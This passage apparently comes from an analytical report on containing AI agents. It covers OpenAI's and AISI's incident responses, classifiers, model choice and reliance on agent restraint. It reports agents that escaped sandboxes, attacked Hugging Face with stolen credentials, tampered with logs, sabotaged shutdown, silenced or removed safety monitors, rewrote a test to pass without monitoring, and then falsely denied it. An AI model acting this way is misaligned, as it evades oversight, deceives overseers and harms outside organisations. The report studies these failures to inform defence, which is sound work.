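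Even an accurate alert would not have been enough by itself. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test run. The new instructions for responders are therefore at least as important as the new monitor. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

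Someone now needs a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as before. This should reduce the damage from a mistaken judgement, but it will also stop some harmless tests. If false alarms become frequent, staff may start to dismiss them too easily.

Monitoring a model's reasoning adds a different source of information. Traffic may look normal to a network monitor, as it did when agents reached the internet through an approved service, but the model's reasoning may show why the agent sent it. This helps only if the model writes down its intentions and can't alter the record. METR found that agents in July tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scorer. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not change the logs its monitors used, and that the models described their deception openly in their reasoning. Another model might not describe its deception there.

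### Containment at AISI

AISI responded faster to its own incident. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to a public project. They stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

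AISI stopped the tests before it understood the whole incident. OpenAI's staff investigated in June but let the test continue. Stopping was easier for AISI, which had 122 runs compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. AISI's staff had also found an attempted attack on a real public project, whereas the activity OpenAI's staff traced on 27 June was inside the company's own network.

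The hour covers only the response. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and now plans to add monitoring that can flag or block such actions immediately. A maintainer outside AISI prevented the worst outcome by refusing the malicious code. Like Hugging Face's security team, that person was independent of everything the testers had built.

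### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI announced a long list of repairs after the intrusion. Some add an independent layer, while others strengthen a layer that already existed.

| Repair | Purpose | Does it add independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Block connections even if one layer fails | Yes, if they differ in code, credentials and rules |
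| Virtual machine sandboxes for high-risk code | Keep an agent away from the host | Only a little; they mainly strengthen one barrier |
| Restricted or replaced support services | Remove ways around the other controls | Yes, by removing a shared cause of failure |
| Network limits that a compromised service can't change | Keep one takeover from opening new routes | Yes, by preventing a cascading failure |
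| Tripwires | Reveal an agent that is exploring where it shouldn't | Yes, through a different source of information |
| Rapid shutdown | Stop many tests at once | Yes, if it works without the systems under attack |
| Regular attacks by OpenAI's own models | Find gaps before other agents do | Partly; the attackers and testers may share blind spots |

The two network layers would not have stopped the July escape by themselves. Agents got out through the approved package service, and a second layer with the same rule would have allowed that traffic too. OpenAI calls the new layers independent, but has not said whether they run different software or have different administrators.

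Replacing the package service probably does more, because several protections depended on it and a single takeover could defeat them. OpenAI removed the service from this research environment on 20 July and now isolates, restricts or replaces the services that high-risk agents can still contact.

The limits on network changes deal with another weakness from July. Agents had used stolen credentials to set up public entry points to OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. If the credentials inside the research environment can't change its network boundary, an agent that steals all of them still can't create such an entry point.

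A tripwire is something that no legitimate program has reason to use, such as a false credential, so any use of it is suspicious. Unlike a detector that looks for known attacks, it works however the agent reached it. It will miss an agent that never touches it, and it won't help if the staff who receive the alert decide to let the agent continue.

Rapid shutdown is the fix that best fits the events of June and July, because the response was often the slow step. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests by type of task, agent or workload. These tools should run outside the research cluster, under separate credentials, because agents became administrators of that cluster on 19 July and could have interfered with any tools running there.

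The regular attacks by OpenAI's own models are useful because networks change. OpenAI points out that several harmless-looking changes, made days apart, can combine to open a gap. A network that passed a test last month may therefore have a gap now. But if the testing model is closely related to the agents being contained, it may overlook the same flaws, or lack a skill that a newer agent has.

### The agent as a shared cause

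Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The arithmetic partly supports this view, because every layer faces the same agent. If the agent is better at hacking than its owner expected, every layer is weaker than expected, even if the layers run different code and different people manage them.

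Suppose the owner of four separate layers doesn't know how skilled a new agent is. There is a 90% chance that it is weak and defeats each layer in 1% of attempts, and a 10% chance that it is strong and defeats each in 41%. The average is still 5%, and for an agent of known skill the layers fail independently. Yet the chance that all four fail in one attempt is

0.9 × 0.01⁴ + 0.1 × 0.41⁴ ≈ 0.28%

This is about 450 times the original 0.000625%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of a breach is about 10% instead of 0.6%, because a strong agent would almost certainly get through and a weak one almost certainly would not. A reliable limit on the agent's hacking ability would remove this risk, but more diverse layers would not.

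## Limiting the agent's hacking ability

The second premise of the argument about permissions is that the agent can find and exploit flaws. This premise is false if the agent's hacking ability is limited enough. In the earlier notation, the reachable set R(*s*) shrinks as the agent's hacking skill *s* falls. Once *s* is too low for even the easiest flaw, the agent can reach only R(0), which is what it could do without exploiting anything.

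R(0) is still larger than the granted set, because it includes what an agent can do with a found password or a harmful combination of permitted actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions an early version that lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Limiting hacking ability therefore makes permissions a reliable limit only if the owner also secures credentials and narrows permissions that allow too much.

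A developer can limit an agent's hacking ability by removing the skill in training, blocking its use, or restricting who gets the most skilled models. The owner can also give the job to a weaker model, or to a strong one with less time and fewer tools.

### Removing skill in training

A model learns about hacking partly from its training text, which includes security manuals and published exploits. In *data filtering*, the developer removes such text before training. In *unlearning*, the developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly at hacking but keeps its other skills. A developer can also leave hacking out of the later training stage, where the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. None of these methods can remove everything a hacker needs to know, because much of it is ordinary programming knowledge, such as how a program uses memory.

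Anthropic tried to limit the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's documentation by the blogger thezvi, rates Opus 4.7 above Opus 4.6 overall but about level with it at hacking. This is consistent with a successful reduction, but confirming it would require a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts.

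Opus 4.7 could still break into a company despite the effort to limit its hacking ability. It carried out the most serious of the intrusions that Anthropic found in its security tests. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, the model extracted credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real.

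Claude Opus 5 provides better evidence because Anthropic published detailed results for it. Anthropic did not train the model on hacking tasks, and SecurityWeek reports that the company presents the model's weaker exploit results as deliberate. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5. The coding score in the last column comes from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

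| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems solved (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% |
| Targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full exploits of flaws it found itself | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploits of known Chrome flaws, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Full exploits of known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at coding and at finding flaws, but is clearly worse at exploiting them. Leaving hacking practice out of its training seems to have barely affected its ordinary work. But Opus 5 produced about 50 times as many Chrome exploits as Opus 4.8, without any training aimed at hacking. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's hacking skill to general improvement, which a developer can't leave out without making the model worse at everything else.

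The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also disappears on weaker targets. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, poorly protected companies. Opus 5 took over one network, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI builds these networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so attacking them probably takes less skill at writing new exploits than attacking a browser does. Leaving hacking practice out of training may therefore do little to protect a neglected company network, even if it helps protect a well-maintained kernel.

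### Blocking hacking with classifiers

A *cyber classifier* leaves the skill in the model and tries to stop its use. Anthropic's classifiers work in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. If it finds signs of hacking, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks by automated testers, and gave extra weight to long tasks like those agents do.

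The best-known use of this method is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model sold as two products. Mythos 5 goes to vetted defenders, and Fable 5 goes to the public with classifiers that send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that this routing limits Fable 5 to about Opus 4.8's performance on hacking tasks.

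Anthropic's list of what the classifiers should block includes writing exploits, privilege escalation, and escapes from containers and virtual machines, which are the main ways an agent could extend its reachable set. It also includes stealing and guessing credentials, which an agent can do without knowing how to exploit flaws. The classifiers should allow secure coding, debugging and the repair of known flaws.

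Sending a flagged request to a weaker model reduces the agent's hacking skill but doesn't eliminate it. Opus 4.8 exploited Firefox in 22 of 250 attempts, and its classifiers catch far fewer harmful requests than Fable 5's. Anthropic says users can turn off the automatic switch, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. This setting is safer for an agent that works unattended, because somebody has to look at what it was doing before it can continue.

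The classifiers on Opus 5 held up well when three outside firms tried to trick them. Trajectory Labs completed one harmful task in about 100 hours, and 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours. Gray Swan's automated attacker also failed, with 150 attempts at each task. But an agent may also try to get around its own classifiers. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At that rate, a million outputs could include up to 100 such attempts.

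#### False alarms

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Within weeks, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

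False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for people who ask single questions, because one task can involve hundreds of requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 200, a coding task that takes 200 requests has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. Long attacks also give the classifier many chances to catch them. If an attack takes ten steps and the classifier independently catches half of all steps, only about one attack in 1,000 gets through. The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, because wording that hides one step may hide the next.

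Anthropic measured the interruptions on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks that involve no deliberate hacking. The classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's requests, in 26% of its attempts. After Anthropic relaxed the rules on searching source code for flaws, the classifiers flagged 5% of Opus 5's requests, in 4% of its attempts.

Diverting responses to a weaker model seems to lower an agent's success rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, an independent benchmark on which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those on which its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Its combined score of 22.0% implies that responses were diverted on about 15% of tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole difference.

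### Restricting who gets the strongest models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and did much the same with Mythos 5. OpenAI announced a broader programme in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals join through an automated identity check, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.4 and can analyse a compiled program without its source code.

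In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a newer model.

Such programmes reduce the number of people who could use a strong model to attack others. They also prevent most companies from putting one on their network without applying for it. But they don't contain the agents of companies that are admitted. An identity check can establish that a bank's security team is honest, but an honest team's agents can still break out, as OpenAI's did in July. GPT 5.6-Cyber, which escaped from virtual machines in the Trail of Bits test, appears to belong to the same line of models. Members of these programmes therefore need strong isolation more than anyone else.

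Restrictions can also make access to a model unreliable. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of Amazon's findings. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals immediately but couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, so companies whose agents depended on it went without it for almost three weeks.

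### Choosing a weaker model

An owner can choose a weaker model without help from its developer. Using Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5 would lower the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro by ten percentage points and its success rate against Chrome from 24% of attempts to 0.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, never produced a full exploit of Chrome. But it completed only 17% of FrontierBench, compared with 44% for Opus 5, so choosing a model that poses less risk can make the agent much worse at difficult work.

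How much the weaker model helps depends on how often agents try to break out. The formula for the chance of a breach shows this if we treat the Chrome results as the success rate *p*, keep the 30% chance of a usable route, and run the agent 1,000 times:

| Success rate of each try | Chance of breach if every run tries | Chance of breach if one run in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (Opus 5) | 30% | 27% |
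| 0.5% (Opus 4.8) | 30% | 1.5% |

Switching to the weaker model cuts the risk by about 95% if few runs try to break out, but hardly at all if every run tries. The real numbers will differ, because the models in the Chrome test were told to attack and had hours to do it. But a weaker model is clearly a much better safeguard for an agent that rarely tries to break out.

Limiting an agent's hacking ability also protects hard targets better than easy ones. Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI, Opus 4.6, an older model, completes an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. An owner who switches to an older model should still assume that it can use an exposed password or a badly configured service.

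### Less time and fewer tools

OpenAI's analysis of the July intrusion gives another reason to limit an agent's effort. In its ExploitGym tests, OpenAI set different limits on how much agents could reason, some far above those in its products. Agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

Difficulty mattered too. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, out of 898, accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

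(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Hard tasks take longer, which could explain part of the link between effort and misbehaviour. But OpenAI set the reasoning limits, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. The size of the effect may be different in other agents, because OpenAI had trained the main model in the intrusion to be unusually persistent.

Extra effort raises the risk in two ways. An agent that is stuck for longer is more likely to try something its owner didn't intend, which raises *w*, the share of runs that try to break out. It also has more time to succeed, which raises *p*. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still getting further into simulated networks as its budget approached 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed.

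How much a limit on effort lowers performance depends on the task. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 44% at its second-highest effort setting. One setting lower, it scored 39% and used 19% fewer tokens. At the lowest setting, it used 64% fewer tokens but scored only 25%. On FrontierCode, which grades whether a code change is ready to use, it did best at medium effort, and at the highest settings it lost marks for changes nobody had asked for. For small repairs, then, limiting effort may not hurt the result and may even improve it.

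A limit works better if it responds to failure. The owner could end a run after several failed attempts at the same step and pass the task to a person, since the agents couldn't solve most of the tasks on the board. However, limits on single runs don't limit a group. If agents can leave notes for one another, 100 short runs may get as far as one long one.

Taking away tools is less effective for coding agents than it looks, because an agent that can run code can write its own network scanner. The owner could let the agent only edit files and have a separate service run the tests, but that service would be running code the agent wrote, so it would need its own sandbox. An agent that only answers questions about documents loses little usefulness if it can't run code, and removing that ability prevents most technical attacks.

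### The overlap with safe coding

A programmer who can't recognise memory errors will probably write some, so removing an agent's skill at finding flaws could make its code less safe and give other agents more to exploit. Anthropic seems to accept this objection. Fable 5 launched with stricter rules, but Anthropic has since let Opus 5, and later Fable 5.1, search source code for flaws at every level of access.

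A coding agent needs to find and fix flaws but seldom needs to exploit them, and developers can separate these skills to some extent. Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many targets as Mythos 5 but built fewer than a third as many full exploits.

The separation is far from complete, as the 99 Chrome exploits show. Anthropic also still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, reasoning that attackers more often lack the source code. This block offers less protection against an owner's own agent, because much of the software around the agent is open source.

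### Skill that returns

Unlearning, which is meant to remove a skill from a model, often suppresses the knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training can restore it. An agent with internet access can also look up what its training left out. OpenAI's agents did something similar on 19 July, when they retrieved a public exploit for the Linux kernel and adapted it.

For most owners, an upgrade is more likely to restore an agent's hacking skill than deliberate retraining, because only the supplier can retrain a hosted model. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 for better coding would also have made its agent much better at hacking, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same. Owners can reduce this risk by testing each new model against a copy of the real system and keeping the old model until the results are in.

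### Defenders and open-weight models

People who defend software need the skills that these methods remove or block. Project Glasswing, for example, depends on models that find flaws, and a security team may have to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic therefore exempts approved defenders from some of its blocks through its Cyber Verification Program.

A company can meet this need without giving every agent hacking ability. Its security team can run a strong model on an isolated copy of the company's software. The agent that fixes failing tests needs different permissions anyway, and it can use a weaker or filtered model.

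Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, and the best of these models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for open-weight models. It found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of an exploit. Several older models from Anthropic and OpenAI did too, which suggests that blocking Fable 5 had kept little from attackers in this case.

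This objection is strong against trying to keep hacking skill from criminals. Restrictions on closed models give defenders some months to patch, which helps only if they use that time. The objection is much weaker for an owner who wants to contain one agent, because a stronger model on somebody else's computer doesn't make the owner's agent more skilled. The exception is an owner who runs an open-weight model, perhaps on a disconnected computer. No supplier filters that model's output, so the owner must add a classifier or rely on the isolation.

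### Tests without classifiers

The strongest models often run with their classifiers off. OpenAI disabled them for the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic did the same for the tests in which its models entered three organisations' systems, although the models kept their safety training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also ran without cyber safeguards at AISI.

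OpenAI found in its evaluations that its production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have caught the behaviour in its own incidents. These claims are plausible because the tasks were openly about hacking. They are weaker evidence that safeguards would catch an agent that starts to hack during ordinary work, as in the Medicare breach, when nothing in the user's request would look suspicious.

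Developers who turn off the classifiers to measure a model's full ability could still run one that raises alerts without blocking anything. In a hacking test, it would raise alerts constantly unless it could distinguish the assigned target from everything else, and no developer has yet shown that a classifier can do this reliably. Until then, limits on hacking ability protect the customers of a released model much better than they protect the company testing the next one.

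### When a less skilled agent is enough

Limiting the agent's hacking ability is the easiest response when the job doesn't need the strongest model. An owner can change the model or its effort setting in minutes, whereas isolation and monitoring take engineers weeks to build. The change may also save money. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and is faster. The company's coding agent, which mostly repairs failing tests, could probably run at medium effort with classifiers on and pass the few tasks it can't finish to a person.

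The same limits keep the agent from doing its job well when the job itself is hacking, or is so hard that only the strongest model with a large budget can do it. A company that searches its own software with a weakened model will miss flaws that a stronger attacker finds. A developer that tests a new model with the classifiers on will underestimate its hacking ability, and may then put it in a sandbox too weak to hold it.

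## Relying on the agent to respect permissions it could break

Some jobs need an agent skilled enough to get past the controls around it. If the owner can't rule out a flaw the agent could exploit, the agent stays within its permissions partly because it chooses to. Authorisation then works as it does for a system administrator who could read every colleague's email but doesn't, because company policy forbids it.

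An agent deserves the same trust only if it knows the limit, recognises when an act would cross it, and then stops, even if that means failing the task. Suppose the company's coding agent knows that payroll data is off limits, and finds a backup of the whole server in a folder it may read. The agent has to realise that the backup contains the payroll file and leave it closed, even if the backup also contains the file it needs in order to fix the test.

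An agent that has been told about a limit may still break it. In 2025, the safety firm Palisade Research gave several models easy maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown if they were warned of one. The Live Science article *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs and its codex-mini did so in 12, while the models from Google, Anthropic and xAI always complied.

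An agent can also lose track of a limit during a long job. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The July intrusion is the largest test so far of whether agents stop when they recognise a limit. According to METR, each agent's ExploitGym instructions were to attack its assigned target through one particular flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents understood that Hugging Face was outside this limit. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks, but found them common, and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

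The agents rarely stopped when they recognised the limit. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. A third refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it considered doing so a serious ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.

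METR searched all of the transcripts (about 1,300) and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. An owner can at least fix the second problem by giving agents a simple way to stop and call a person, although nobody has shown that the July agents would have used it.

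The agents could obey a limit when they accepted the authority behind it. One of them found email credentials in the outside program the group had taken over, and asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The agents deferred to one another on this fairly small matter while overriding the instructions that should have kept them away from Hugging Face altogether.

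The 90% figure overstates how often an ordinary agent would join an attack, because these agents had already chosen to spend hours on an unauthorised board full of plans for cheating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 took part in the attack. That is about 3.5% if the total was 20,000, and less if it was higher. But this percentage probably understates how likely an ordinary agent would be to join, since most of the others never found the board and so never had to decide.

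Training had weakened the agents' restraint by rewarding unauthorised behaviour, sometimes in small tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of its environment, changed the time directly, and earned a reward for it.

### Routine instructions read as permission

In July, agents crossed a limit they had recognised. In two cases from October 2026, OpenAI's agents instead reasoned that a limit didn't apply. Each time, they were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company when they weakened the system that monitors agents for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

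On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from staff feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service. A researcher had told it not to post anything there while it searched. When the monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent working under the first, agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the subagent emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human heard about them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

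OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A GPT-6 Astra agent was adapting a program to match some existing code, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it loosened this rule, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor, and they replaced a test that required monitoring with one that passed only if there was no monitoring. The user later asked the main agent whether it had removed the monitor, and it said no.

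Neither agent seems to have needed an exploit. Their work let them change the code that contained the monitoring, so their granted access probably allowed these acts, and only a rule protected the monitor.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't yet know why. The agents may have been too eager to finish, which it calls "benign" over-persistence, or they may tend to avoid being monitored. The false denial is hard to explain if the agent honestly misread its instructions, because an agent that believed it had permission had no reason to hide what it did. But it might have lost track of what its subagent had done.

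CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that, besides these two cases, OpenAI had seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off. No automatic check stopped either of the October runs. OpenAI has since specifically instructed a separate reviewing model to block any attempt to disable monitoring, so the protection no longer depends only on how the working agent interprets its instructions.

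Conflicting instructions can lead an agent to break a sandbox. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The project's own instructions said to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked the upload, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then submitted its results.

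Earlier models had given up at the same point. An owner who watched them would have thought they respected the sandbox, when they were only less persistent or less skilled. Good behaviour by a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

Owners can prevent some of these misreadings by stating which rules no later instruction overrides and having ordinary software attach those rules, word for word, to every job one agent hands to another. The Astra agent could not then have softened "never" to "as appropriate" in the handoff, although it could still have ignored the rule.

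### What better instructions achieve

The most hopeful evidence comes from a test that OpenAI built after the intrusion. It measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI first tested the model with the short, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models. It also tested the model in the production version of Codex, its coding agent, which includes standing instructions to stay within bounds and the software that normally surrounds the model. In the production version, the rate of attacks could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the generic instructions.

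OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. It gives no starting rate, so readers can't work out from "less than 1% of baseline" how many runs still attack outside infrastructure. If half of all runs did so before, up to one in 200 still would. The experiments also changed the instructions and the software together, so they can't show which caused the drop. Elsewhere, OpenAI attributes a similar drop to the software and instructions of ChatGPT, not Codex. Still, a hundredfold effect is large enough to give deployers good reason to use the production setup, including for internal tests.

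AISI's tests suggest that agents' limits should be stated explicitly. AISI had not told its agents to avoid misusing their internet access or manipulating people, and they took unsanctioned actions in 8% of the runs. It was previously unclear whether models with safety training needed such instructions.

None of AISI's agents tried to break out of the sandbox in 122 runs, although agents often explore a sandbox to see what they can reach. This is mildly encouraging, but the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 2.4%, and agents that already had internet access had little to gain from breaking out.

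Developers can also train a model to follow rules. In 2025, OpenAI and the research firm Apollo Research trained two models to read a list of principles, such as a ban on covert actions, and reason about it before acting. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* that covert actions fell about thirtyfold but some serious failures remained. The models sometimes justified breaking the principles by misquoting them or making up new ones. They also often realised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

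The same doubt applies to newer results. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also directly tests how Astra responds to limits. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes the standard for one such test, which the model passes if it neither retries a denied action nor tries to get around the denial. This is a good definition of respecting a permission, but Transformer points out that Astra can detect when it is being evaluated, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is safe or just detected the test. In October, during real work, an Astra agent removed its monitor and then denied having done so.

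### A hundredfold drop when thousands of agents run

Suppose that a usable route exists and that 5% of agents try to get past their permissions. Better instructions then cut this a hundredfold, to 0.05%. How much that helps depends on how many agents are running and how skilled they are. The table uses the earlier formula for the chance of a breach, with illustrative numbers:

| Agents run | Expected tries before the drop | Expected tries after it | Chance of breach after it, if 1 try in 100 succeeds | Chance of breach after it, if 1 try in 4 succeeds |
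|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 92% |

A hundredfold drop in attempts protects a company that runs 1,000 modestly skilled agents very well, cutting the chance of a breach from 39% to 0.5%. A developer that runs 20,000 highly skilled agents, a scale OpenAI has reached, is still likely to have a breach, because about ten of them still try and each has a good chance of success. The drop has the same effect as running a hundredth as many agents, so a company that becomes more confident and runs a hundred times as many has the same risk as before the drop.

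The calculation assumes that agents decide independently, but in July they didn't. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face when one of them showed that it could read the company's private files. METR found that participation then rose to over 90% within hours. An agent that would never start an attack may join one that is succeeding. Agents that follow instructions when working alone may therefore be less likely to follow them once a few others have broken them and shared the results, and the drop that OpenAI measured may not carry over to such a group.

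### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If developers could show that their models reliably choose to stay within bounds, owners would have less reason to worry about these few exceptions. Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to assess this. One danger considered in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, is that its models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which explains the report's reasoning, describes this as the most formal of the report's three threat models. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

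METR reviewed the report in October. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it questioned Anthropic's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

An owner also needs to know why the risk was rated low. If the reason is that the models can't yet do enough damage, the rating becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable, even if their behaviour stays the same. The rating also concerns catastrophes, so it is weak evidence about smaller breaches, such as those in which Anthropic's own models entered several organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests.

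### Whether to depend on restraint at all

AISI concluded from its incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." On this view, an owner should design every control as though the agent will attack it. The events of July and October support this rule, since agents ignored limits they understood and explained away clearly stated ones. No test can yet reliably distinguish a model that respects a boundary from one that complies because it has noticed it is being tested.

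Researchers quoted by Axios expect better security controls alone to fail as agents become more capable, so developers must also make agents less inclined to attack. The evidence from 2026 supports this too. Agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, in full-featured virtual machines and in a network that AISI had designed to have no easy way in. An owner can't show that a new control will stop the next agent, and a skilled agent that keeps trying gets many chances to break it.

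An owner can accept both positions, because AISI's rule is about how to design a control and the researchers' claim is about how well controls will work. The owner can build the sandbox to contain a hostile agent, then choose the best-behaved agent to run in it. Even OpenAI, which reported the hundredfold drop, is tightening its isolation and monitoring as well as its training.

The conflict arises when an agent's job requires dangerous permissions. An agent that maintains a company's monitoring software has to be able to change it, and so can weaken it without breaking any access control. Read strictly, AISI's rule would forbid giving that job to an agent or a human administrator. That is too strict for most companies, but it is right where one failure would be irreversible.

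Elsewhere, the company can rely less on the agent's choice by requiring a person to approve each change to the monitoring and by running a second monitor that the agent has no permission to edit. If the company still couldn't recover from the agent ignoring its instructions, it should keep that job for people.
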